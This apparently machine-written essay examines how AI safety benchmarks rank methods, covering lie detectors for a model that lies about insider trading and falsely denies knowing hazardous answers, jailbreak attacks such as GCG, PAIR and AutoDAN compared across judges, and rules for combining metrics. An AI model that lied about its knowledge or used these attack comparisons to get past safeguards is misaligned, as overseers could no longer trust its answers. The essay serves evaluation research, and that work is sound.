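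Al Zami and colleagues provide a fairer comparison at layer 40, using thresholds set on each dataset's own honest answers. The comparison includes a "knowledge direction", which contrasts the model's activity on questions it can answer with its activity on questions nobody can answer.

| Detector (layer 40) | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Recall at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 21% | 42% | 56% |
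| Base probe | 0.778 | 32% | 53% | 66% |

The ranking reverses completely at equal alarm rates. The 1% column is the least certain because one dataset has only 100 honest answers, so its threshold depends on about one of them, but the order is the same at 5% and 10%.

Much of the reversal probably comes from how a complete failure on one type of lie affects each metric's average. On lies about insider trading, the base probe's AUROC is 0.338, meaning that it usually gives honest answers higher deception scores than lies. This lowers its average AUROC, but its recall on that dataset cannot fall below zero. Without insider trading, the base probe also leads on average AUROC, by 0.89 to 0.81. A developer worried about that type of lie should look at the separate results.

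A detector can also reach high recall without detecting lies. In one of the datasets, the model denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can answer. On this dataset, the base probe at layer 40 has an AUROC of 0.936 but flags none of the 139 lies at the Alpaca threshold. The knowledge-denial contrast has a slightly lower AUROC, 0.919, and flags 88% of the lies, but it also flags 95% of the honest replies in which the model says it doesn't know. Most of the lies are denials and few of the honest answers are, so a rule that flagged every denial would reach an AUROC of 0.916 without using the model's internals. Al Zami and colleagues recommend testing detectors on lies and honest answers with the same wording, and reporting recall at a fixed threshold alongside AUROC.

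The labels are less certain for lies than for hallucinations, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct in one of the five datasets, where Llama chooses wrong answers to hazardous questions. The checking model disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on honest answers. It makes mistakes too, but if even half of its disagreements are right, about one in six supposed lies in that dataset has a faulty label.

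Cooney and colleagues avoided this problem in their own tests by keeping only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed what it believed. They point out that this favours a detector that reads the reasoning. That detector had the highest balanced accuracy, 0.82, but the result is little evidence of how well it would detect lies that leave no trace in the reasoning.

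## Combining several metrics into one ranking

A developer who can deploy only one detector has to weigh AUROC against recall at a fixed threshold. Many benchmarks make this tradeoff for their readers by combining the metrics into one score and publishing a single overall ranking. That score is itself a metric, and it depends on the rule used to combine the others.

### Five rules and three winners

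The table gives invented scores for five defences against jailbreaks. Higher is better in every column.

| Defence | Attacks blocked (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | Answer quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 96 | 4 |
| B | 90 | 94 | 7 |
| C | 88 | 93 | 9 |
| D | 70 | 85 | 6 |
| E | 60 | 76 | 5 |

Averaging the raw scores puts A first with 64.0, just ahead of B (63.7) and C (63.3). Answer quality has little effect on the average because its scale only goes up to 10, so A's poor answers barely lower its score.

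Rescaling the columns before averaging gives each one a similar influence. A common method sets the worst score in a column to 0 and the best to 1, and places the others proportionally in between. C then ranks first with an average of 0.91, against 0.81 for B and 0.67 for A.

The Borda count, a voting rule, averages ranks instead of scores. B ranks second on every metric, so its average rank is 2.0, ahead of A and C, which both average 2.3.

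Pairwise majority compares methods two at a time, and the one that does better on more metrics wins the comparison. Method A wins overall because it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

The Pareto set excludes a method only if some other method is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. B beats D and E on every metric, so the set contains A, B and C, and the reader makes the final choice among them.

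Two of these rules also depend on which methods are compared. If we remove D and E, which nobody would choose, C falls from first to last on the rescaled average, and A replaces B at the top of the Borda count. The low scores of D and E had widened the ranges of the first two columns, so C's small deficits there counted for little after rescaling. Rescaling to fixed limits avoids this problem. If we multiply answer quality by 10 instead, C wins with or without D and E.

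In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found the same instability in HELM MMLU, which tests language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. They ranked 15 models on world history by their average rank for accuracy, speed and brevity, then added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Opus's speed rank by one place without changing GPT-3.5's. Adding one model reversed the order of at least one pair of models in 44 of the 57 subjects.

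### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority does not have this problem. As *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out, its verdict on two models depends only on how those two compare. But it may not produce a ranking at all. Suppose three metrics rank three methods like this:

- Metric 1: A, B, C
- Metric 2: B, C, A
- Metric 3: C, A, B

Method A beats method B on metrics 1 and 3, B beats method C on metrics 1 and 2, and C beats A on metrics 2 and 3. Each method loses to another on two of the three metrics, so ranking them by which wins on the most metrics in each pair can't put any of them first.

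Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern on MMLU's formal logic questions. By accuracy, the order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5; by speed, it was Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4; and by brevity, it was GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5. They found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any three of six metrics.

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is general. Suppose we want a rule that turns several rankings into one consistent ranking, without cycles. We might ask it to meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* sets out for voters and which apply equally to metrics:

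- The rule can handle every possible combination of rankings.
- If every metric puts one method above another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single metric always decides the result.
- The combined order of two methods depends only on how the metrics order those two.

With three or more methods and at least two metrics, no rule meets all four conditions. The Borda count violates the last one, and pairwise majority sometimes fails to produce a consistent ranking.

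The theorem covers only rules that rank methods using nothing but their order on each metric. Every such rule fails on some combination of rankings, but that combination may never arise in a particular benchmark. An average of scores on fixed scales also uses the size of the gaps and can satisfy all the other conditions, but it requires an assumption about how much a point on one metric is worth on another. The theorem doesn't cover the Pareto set either, because the Pareto set doesn't rank its members.

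### When pairwise majority works

Gordienko and colleagues looked for conditions under which pairwise majority always gives a consistent ranking, and tested three:

- The rankings are single-peaked: the methods fit on a line such that each metric has a favourite point and likes methods less the further they are from it on either side.
- The rankings are group-separable: any group of three or more methods splits into two parts, and each metric ranks one part entirely above the other. The metrics may disagree about which part is better.
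- The metrics nearly agree: no two of them differ on more than one pair of methods.

The first two also require an odd number of metrics. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that the rankings in the cycle above are not single-peaked. A single-peaked metric never ranks the middle of three methods last, but each method in the cycle comes last on one metric, so no order of the methods along the line makes all the rankings single-peaked.

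On MMLU's questions about human ageing, a later preview version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the original GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The three models fit on a line with the original GPT-4 in the middle, because no metric ranked it last. It also beat each of the others on two of the three metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues then applied pairwise majority to accuracy, time and length for 83 sets of models in all 57 subjects, a total of 4,731 configurations. The ranking was consistent in 3,825 of these, or 81%. At least one of the three conditions held in 3,081 of the consistent cases, and none held in the other 744.

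This success rate is less encouraging than it looks, because three unrelated metrics would also give a consistent ranking roughly 80% of the time over sets of these sizes. Thirty-five of the 83 sets contain only three models, and three random rankings of three models form a cycle only one time in 18. On the one set with nine models, the paper's figures imply that accuracy, time and length rarely if ever produced a consistent ranking. But pairwise majority worked in practically every case when the three metrics were all versions of accuracy, and so measured nearly the same thing.

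Even without a full ranking, one method may beat all the others. Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking for such a method and, if there is none, reporting the smallest group whose members each beat every method outside it. They tried this on 80 OpenML datasets, comparing seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time. The comparison produced a full ranking on 40 datasets and only a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the smallest group contained fewer than seven classifiers.

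### How much the weights matter

Averaging several metrics into one score requires choosing a weight for each, and equal weighting is also a choice. Three recent studies tested how much these choices change a ranking. The studies used benchmarks that don't measure safety, so their results don't show how stable safety rankings are, but the same checks would work on a safety benchmark.

The AssetOpsBench competition tested AI agents on industrial maintenance. Eleven teams qualified for the final ranking by entering both a planning track and an execution track, and the score for each track was

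track score = 0.6 × public score + 0.3 × hidden score + 0.1 × t-match

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) found that the public and hidden scores ran from 0 to 100, while t-match, a measure of similarity in meaning, ran from 0 to 1. T-match was supposed to carry a tenth of the weight in a track score, but it added at most 0.05 points. The top two teams were 0.227 points apart. Multiplying t-match by 100 swaps them, and also swaps third and fourth place. Planning counted for 40% of the final score and execution for 60%, and the top two would also have swapped if execution had counted for less than about 56%.

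Patel and colleagues recalculated the ranking under 80 combinations of track weights and t-match scales. The official winner came first in only 44% of them. Kendall's tau with the official ranking averaged 0.61, so a typical alternative reversed about one pair of teams in five. The t-match scale had more effect than the track weights. The 80 combinations overstate the uncertainty, though, because some are extreme, such as ignoring one track completely. The scale error is stronger evidence against the official result because correcting it requires no unusual weights.

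*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks 4,576 language models by their average score on six tests. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, rank the models almost identically (Spearman's correlation is 0.96), so the average counts nearly the same information twice. Dropping MMLU-Pro kept the overall ranking similar (Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is 0.946) but moved the top model to fourth place.

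They also drew 10,000 sets of random weights. The first column below gives each weight's standard deviation around the equal share of 17%, calculated from the distributions they used.

| Typical change in each weight | How often the leader changed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 12% |
| 7 percentage points | 19% |
| 14 percentage points | 38% |
| 29 percentage points | 63% |

With so many models, small gaps in score at the top could be enough to cause these changes in rank. A shortlist would be more stable, since nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten when MMLU-Pro was removed. The top-ranked model placed 441st on the mathematics test, so it would be a poor choice for mathematics however the tests are weighted.

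Weights cannot fix a conflict between two tests. If r is the correlation between them, Sha and Zhao prove that no weighted average of the two can have a correlation above

√((1 + r)/2)

with both. Among 188 well-known models, the correlation between the mathematics test and a reasoning test called MuSR was −0.64, which gives a limit of 0.42. Across all 4,576 models the correlation was about 0.5, and the limit rises to 0.87. The same combined score can therefore be a fair summary for one group of models and a poor one for another.

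*PhysicsBench* (Lee, Jeong and Kang, 2026), a more stable case, ranks models that generate shapes or predict physical quantities for engineers. It compares the models in pairs across all the metrics and gives more credit for beating strong models. It also weights each metric by 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the sum of its absolute correlations with the other metrics. If two of three metrics rank the models identically and the third is unrelated to them, the weights are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, so the first two together count as much as the third.

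They varied three settings of this rule, one at a time. Across 168 comparisons, the average tau-b with the original ranking was 0.98, and the top model stayed the same in 160. In five of the other eight, the top two models were almost tied.

The choice of rule mattered much more than its settings. Mean tau-b was only 0.72 with a ranking by rescaled average and 0.75 with the Borda count, and on one task the values fell to 0.29 and 0.31. Lee and colleagues argue that the rankings should differ, because simple averages count similar metrics twice. But their correction can also reward a bad metric, because one that produced only noise would have almost no correlation with the others and would therefore get the highest weight.

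### When one combined rank is defensible

A single rank is easiest to defend when the metrics are noisy measures of the same property, because averaging them cancels some of the noise. Even then, readers need to know how much the metrics disagree. LATEC shows this by reporting the spread of each method's ranks alongside their mean.

A combined rank is also reasonable when the intended use determines how much each metric should count. A developer who knows how common lies are and how bad each kind of error is can rank lie detectors by expected harm. Anyone who disagrees with the result can dispute a specific assumption.

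The case for a single ranking is much weaker when readers have different needs. OpenUnlearning's overall score ranks GradDiff last if it includes privacy and first if it doesn't, so separate rankings for erasing personal records and for removing dangerous knowledge would serve readers better. PhysicsBench publishes one ranking for quality alone and another that also counts cost. In one comparison of three models, the best on quality came last when the ranking also counted size and speed.

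Averages also let a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. In the invented table, A ranks first on the raw average despite an answer quality of 4 out of 10. If users would abandon a model that scored below 6 on answer quality, a benchmark could exclude A and E before ranking the rest. The minimum needs as much justification as a weight, because raising it to 8 would leave only C.

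The Pareto set requires neither weights nor minimums, but it can include too many methods to be useful. On memorization, privacy and utility, it would keep five of OpenUnlearning's eight methods. A tiny gap also counts as much as a large one. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested three combinations of defences on GPT-5.4-mini. The one with two input guards and two output guards drops out of the Pareto set because the largest combination does better on security, answer quality and refusals of harmless prompts, but the difference in refusals is only one prompt out of 250. Benchmark designers who publish a Pareto set should therefore decide in advance how small a gap counts as a tie.

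## Reporting whether a ranking survives another metric

However a benchmark combines its metrics, a single published ranking doesn't tell readers which parts of the order depend on the designers' choices. Designers can show this by reporting seven things:

1. The claim they want to test and the metric they chose for it, both fixed before anyone sees results.
2. The reasonable alternatives to that metric, with the reason for admitting each.
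3. Every method's score under every metric.
4. Kendall's tau between the rankings.
5. The pairwise comparisons that come out the same way under all the metrics.
6. The uncertainty in those comparisons.
7. Any evidence that the main metric tracks an outside criterion, such as human labels or known ground truth.

Researchers need to state their claim before choosing alternative metrics, because the claim determines which alternatives are reasonable. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a new jailbreak has an attack success rate of 65% and an older one 40%. Reporting that the judge counted more successes for the new attack only describes the result, but researchers who call the new attack superior have to specify what it is better at. Phrase matching is a reasonable alternative if they mean getting a model to stop refusing, but not if they mean obtaining usable instructions.

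### Which comparisons hold among the eight attacks

Nguyen and colleagues compared eight jailbreaks using three judges: phrase matching, a fine-tuned classifier, and a language model applying the StrongREJECT criteria. Their comparison contains enough information to check whether the ranking under one judge survives under another. The figures here are each attack's average success rate over the three models.

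Eight attacks make 28 pairs. Phrase matching and the StrongREJECT-style judge rank seven pairs in the same order and 20 in opposite orders, and one pair ties under phrase matching. The tau between these two judges is therefore (7 − 20)/28, or −0.46.

Only five of the 28 comparisons hold under all three judges, and in each of the five, another attack beats the in-context attack. Three unrelated rankings would agree on a quarter of the pairs on average, or seven of 28, so five is no more than chance would produce.

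The next table shows how robust those five comparisons are. The second column gives each attack's smallest lead over the in-context attack under any judge, and the last column shows whether the in-context attack ever came out ahead on any individual model.

| Attack | Smallest lead (points) | Lead in standard errors | Behind on any model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 5.3 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Rewriting | 7.3 | 1.6 | No |
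| GCG | 11.3 | 2.4 | Yes |
| AutoDAN | 5.3 | 2.4 | No |
| Persuasive prompts | 5.3 | 2.4 | No |

AutoDAN's lead of 5.3 points is more certain than PAIR's lead of the same size. AutoDAN's lead comes from the classifier, which gave both attacks rates close to zero, and such rates vary less by chance. The standard errors are rough because they treat all 150 results for each attack as independent, although the same 50 requests were used on all three models.

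PAIR and rewriting each lead by less than two standard errors. GCG's average lead is larger, but on Vicuna the StrongREJECT-style judge rated GCG successful on 34% of requests and the in-context attack successful on 44%.

A paper with these results could defensibly conclude that, on average over three small open models, the GCG, AutoDAN and persuasive-prompt attacks, as configured here, succeeded more often than the in-context attack under all three judges, but that no two of the seven other attacks kept the same order under every judge. The words "as configured here" matter because persuasive prompts got five responses per request and the in-context attack got one. The paper should also state that it has no human labels to show which judge is right about these responses.

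This is a much weaker conclusion than any one judge's ranking would have suggested.

### Multiverse analysis

Psychologists developed a similar kind of reporting for choices in data analysis. Before running a statistical test, they must decide which participants to exclude and how to group the rest, and several options are often equally reasonable. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) proposes running the analysis under every reasonable combination of these choices and reporting all the results.

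Steegen et al. demonstrate their method on a study of 275 women, which had reported that the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). The researchers had chosen which days of the menstrual cycle counted as fertile, how to estimate the start of the next period, who counted as single, and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles or uncertain dates. Steegen et al. took alternatives from the same research team's other papers where they could. This gave 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, 60 of which were inconsistent. Only seven of the remaining 120 (6%) produced a significant result, close to the 5% expected on average if there were no effect.

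The full set of results also shows which choices change the result. In a second, larger study, the result for social attitudes depended mainly on the classification of women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". It was almost always significant when these women counted as single, but not when they counted as being in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have made this choice unnecessary and reduced the 120 combinations in the first study to 40. Similarly, a precise definition of a successful jailbreak would rule out some judges before the comparison starts.

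Benchmark designers need to report rankings under alternative metrics even if they chose the main metric before seeing any scores. Steegen et al. point out that preregistration stops researchers from choosing an option because they like its result, but readers still see only one combination of choices and can't tell whether others would give the same result.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) propose a closely related method in *Specification curve analysis*. Researchers list the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant, plot the results from all of them in order, and test whether the results as a whole could have arisen without a real effect. The non-redundancy condition also matters for benchmarks, because near-copies such as deletion, insertion and pixel flipping should not count as three separate alternatives.

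Researchers have used the approach in machine learning. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) lists the evaluation metric among the choices a multiverse can cover, along with the dataset and model architecture. In one of its case studies, conclusions about which optimizer trains a model best depended heavily on the learning rate.

### Measures of instability from other fields

The reversal rate is the share of pairs of methods that switch order when part of the evaluation changes. Without ties it equals (1 − tau)/2, so it contains the same information as tau but is easier to read. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, used it to compare several sources of instability in a benchmark of methods that predict which genes control which others.

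| What changes | Reversed pairs | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which possible gene links count | 22 of 135 | 16.3% |
| Which tissue the data come from | 26 of 135 | 19.3% |
| Which reference network counts as correct | 34 of 106 | 32.1% |
| How the software matches gene names | 0 of 165 | 0% |

When Kendiukhov shuffled the methods' scores at random, the rate for the first kind of change averaged 50%. The real rankings were therefore far from arbitrary, though not every comparison was reliable. By contrast, switching between phrase matching and the StrongREJECT-style judge reverses 20 of 27 untied pairs, or 74%.

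Kendiukhov also splits a change in one method's lead over another into two parts. The lead is written as b × g, where b is the share of candidate links that are real and g is the lead divided by that share. When the set of candidates changes,

change in lead = (b₂ − b₁) × g₁ + b₂ × (g₂ − g₁)

Suppose b rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and g falls from 0.5 to −0.1. The lead goes from 0.05 to −0.02, a change of −0.07. The rise in b contributes +0.05 and the fall in g contributes −0.12, so the methods change places even though the higher share of real links alone would have widened the lead.

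In all 22 reversals, the second part worked against the original leader. Kendiukhov presents this as evidence against the common assumption that changes in the share of real links cause reversals, but the result follows from the formula, because b is always positive and so the lead can change sign only if g does. The split can still show how much of a change comes from each part, and it implies that dividing scores by b will never undo a reversal.

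A reversal is more likely when two methods have similar scores. Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* for metrics that score how well a caption fits an image. They define the risk of a ranking flip as the probability that two captioning systems change places after an edit that should not affect the score. For systems 0.7% apart on CLIPScore, a widely used metric, the risk was about 28% when they turned the image upside down and 36% when they moved the main object. To check that such edits were harmless, they showed people 480 pairs of versions, and in 97.3% of the pairs, most people found both acceptable.

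The paper's formula gives this risk for a single image. A leaderboard averages over many images, so its ranking could be much more stable than these figures suggest.

The same idea applies to reversals among the eight attacks. Twelve pairs are 22 to 34 points apart under phrase matching, and the StrongREJECT-style judge reverses all twelve. Gaps that large are hard to attribute to chance, so the reversals are not just near-ties.

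Another approach measures how much data would have to change to alter the ranking. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) audits leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes between pairs of answers. It estimates each vote's influence on the models' scores, changes the most influential votes, and recalculates the ranking. In a set of 57,477 votes, reversing three or deleting five was enough to change the top model.

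These are worst cases, because the researchers picked the votes deliberately. Changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected tau. When they also required the two models' confidence intervals to separate in the new order, they needed about 13 times as many changes on average across several datasets. The counts still help identify fragile comparisons. Under the StrongREJECT-style judge, changing two verdicts would be enough to put AutoDAN ahead of DeepInception, while moving DeepInception above persuasive prompts would take 24 changes.

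### Which alternatives to admit

Adding a bad metric can make a sound ranking look unstable. Steegen et al. accept that when one option is clearly the most appropriate, variation across the others is uninformative. But they warn against keeping only the most plausible options, since the aim is to include every choice that a competent researcher might have made.

There is good reason to exclude phrase matching from the comparison of attacks, because it did so badly against human ratings when Souly and colleagues tested it. But excluding it only raises the number of comparisons that hold from five to seven, with persuasive prompts now consistently ahead of DeepInception and GCG ahead of rewriting. Phrase matching is therefore not the main reason the ranking is unstable.

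Dropping the StrongREJECT-style judge instead would have a much larger effect, because phrase matching and the classifier agree on 22 of the 28 comparisons. They agree partly because both count translations of the request as successful attacks. Researchers who reported results from only those two judges could present a stable ranking that puts a largely useless attack first.

This example supports another objection, that authors can choose whichever alternatives suit them. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) limit that freedom in *SafetyRepro*. They compared three language models on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias, hate speech and excessive refusal, varying the prompt, the number of examples, the randomness of the output and the scoring method. They included only options whose use in earlier work they could document, and fixed the list before seeing results. A core tier held options that the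 benchmarks or standard software already used, and a stress tier held options from related research.

For each pair of models, they count the configurations in which each one wins:

flip rate = smaller number of wins / number of configurations

If one model wins in 36 of 48 configurations and the other in 12, the flip rate is 0.25, and the maximum possible is 0.5. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models changed places. On XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, all six possible orders of the three models occurred, five within the core tier alone.

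The flip rate still depends on which options are listed, and Li and colleagues don't claim their list is representative of what researchers do. They also decided which comparisons to highlight after seeing the results. An admission rule makes selective reporting easier to detect, but it can't make the selection neutral.

Outsiders could choose the alternative metrics instead. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) describes a procedure for this and applies it to a psychology project covering many languages. A safety benchmark could invite nominations from the developers of competing methods, who have a reason to look for metrics on which their rivals do badly. But they also have a reason to nominate bad metrics that favour their own methods, so someone would still have to enforce the admission rule.

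### The cost of checking

The effort of checking a ranking against alternatives depends mostly on whether they need new outputs. Researchers can apply a second judge to saved responses, and Nguyen and colleagues note that a fair comparison requires all judges to score the same responses. Kendiukhov's analysis used only existing benchmark results. Changing the prompt or the training means running the models again. Li and colleagues needed 1,764 runs to fill a grid of 612 scores because they ran each randomised configuration five times. Human labels for an outside criterion are often the largest expense.

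The number of combinations also grows quickly. *IPMAN* (2026) discusses an analysis of political science research with 3.6 billion specifications, and argues that the usual charts make it hard to see what individual specifications contribute. A very large grid is therefore not always worth running. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that a smaller set of models chosen on theoretical grounds often gives clearer insights. For most safety benchmarks, two or three metrics that make different assumptions would be a sensible start.

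Testing only the pairs with close scores would also save effort, but it would miss many reversals. Kendiukhov tested a screening rule that flags a pair if the gap is small enough for an ordinary change in the evaluation to reverse it. The rule caught 64% of reversals, and only 24% of the pairs it flagged reversed. It would also have missed the twelve pairs of attacks that changed places despite gaps of more than 20 points.

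### When the metric matters least

The choice of metric sometimes matters less than other parts of the evaluation. *RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) tested 16 models that convert images of documents into text. It recalculated the ranking with different metrics, kinds of page, and ways of matching a model's text to the correct text.

| What changes | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Metric: edit distance and BLEU | 0.70 |
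| Metric: edit distance and METEOR | 0.77 |
| Metric: BLEU and METEOR | 0.87 |
| Type of document (average) | 0.48 |
| Page layout (average) | 0.49 |
| Format of the correct text, matched section by section (average) | about 0.33 |

Afolabi and Lee conclude that metric choice is the most stable part of the evaluation. Their result is a good reason to vary the test material as well as the metric. But it is weak evidence that metrics rarely matter, because all three of their metrics measure how closely one text matches another and would be expected to agree. Phrase matching and the StrongREJECT criteria differ from each other much more than these three do.

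The conclusion also depends on what counts as part of the metric. The format of the correct text and the matching rule count as metric settings here because both affect the score a given output receives. By that definition, the largest disagreement in the table comes from the metric. The same output from one model, GLM-OCR, ranked second with one combination of format and matching rule and 13th with another.

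Even a high tau did not protect first place. The model dots.ocr led on edit distance, while Youtu-Parsing led on both BLEU and METEOR.

### What existing guidance asks for

Several recent checklists cover parts of this procedure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes ten items to report for attribution methods. They include the fill value or other reference, the number of samples, a check that the explanation depends on the model, known weaknesses, and at least one metric of faithfulness and one of stability (which LATEC calls robustness).

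This item would not reveal most of the disagreements between faithfulness metrics. Stability is a different property from faithfulness, so a paper could meet the requirement with a single faithfulness metric even if another would reverse its ranking. Elsewhere, Sarpong and Commey give the better advice to use several diverse metrics and report where they disagree. Their worked examples also show how easily authors can miss details. The first reports a faithfulness score but no stability score, and the second gives an insertion score without stating what filled the removed pixels.

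For attacks, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting the definition of success, the number of responses, the stopping rule and the judge's exact version and prompt. They would test judges against human labels and for consistency after changes that should not matter, such as different formatting. They also prefer to report compliance, severity of harm and cost separately, because a single score would hide what each contributes. Readers could then work out which comparisons survive a change of judge, but they would have to do the calculation themselves.

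Official guidance has concentrated on other problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected comments until March 31, 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmarks of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the aim is to make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, uses statistical models to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy more precisely, and tests this approach on 22 language models. Such estimates help to show whether a gap in scores could be due to chance, but not whether a different metric would reverse it.

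The July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes including the UK AI Security Institute, covers how to run automated evaluations. It excludes interpreting results and adversarial safety testing, so it gives no rule for deciding which conclusions a ranking of jailbreaks supports.

The proposals by Li and colleagues and by Afolabi and Lee come closest to the full procedure. Li and colleagues provide a template for disclosing the configuration behind a score, and Afolabi and Lee ask benchmark developers to publish a profile of how stable their rankings are under reasonable design choices. Neither proposal would replace evidence from an outside criterion. Afolabi and Lee acknowledge that nobody yet knows which of their scoring protocols agrees best with human judgment, so their profile can show that GLM-OCR's rank is uncertain but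 not whether second or 13th is more accurate.
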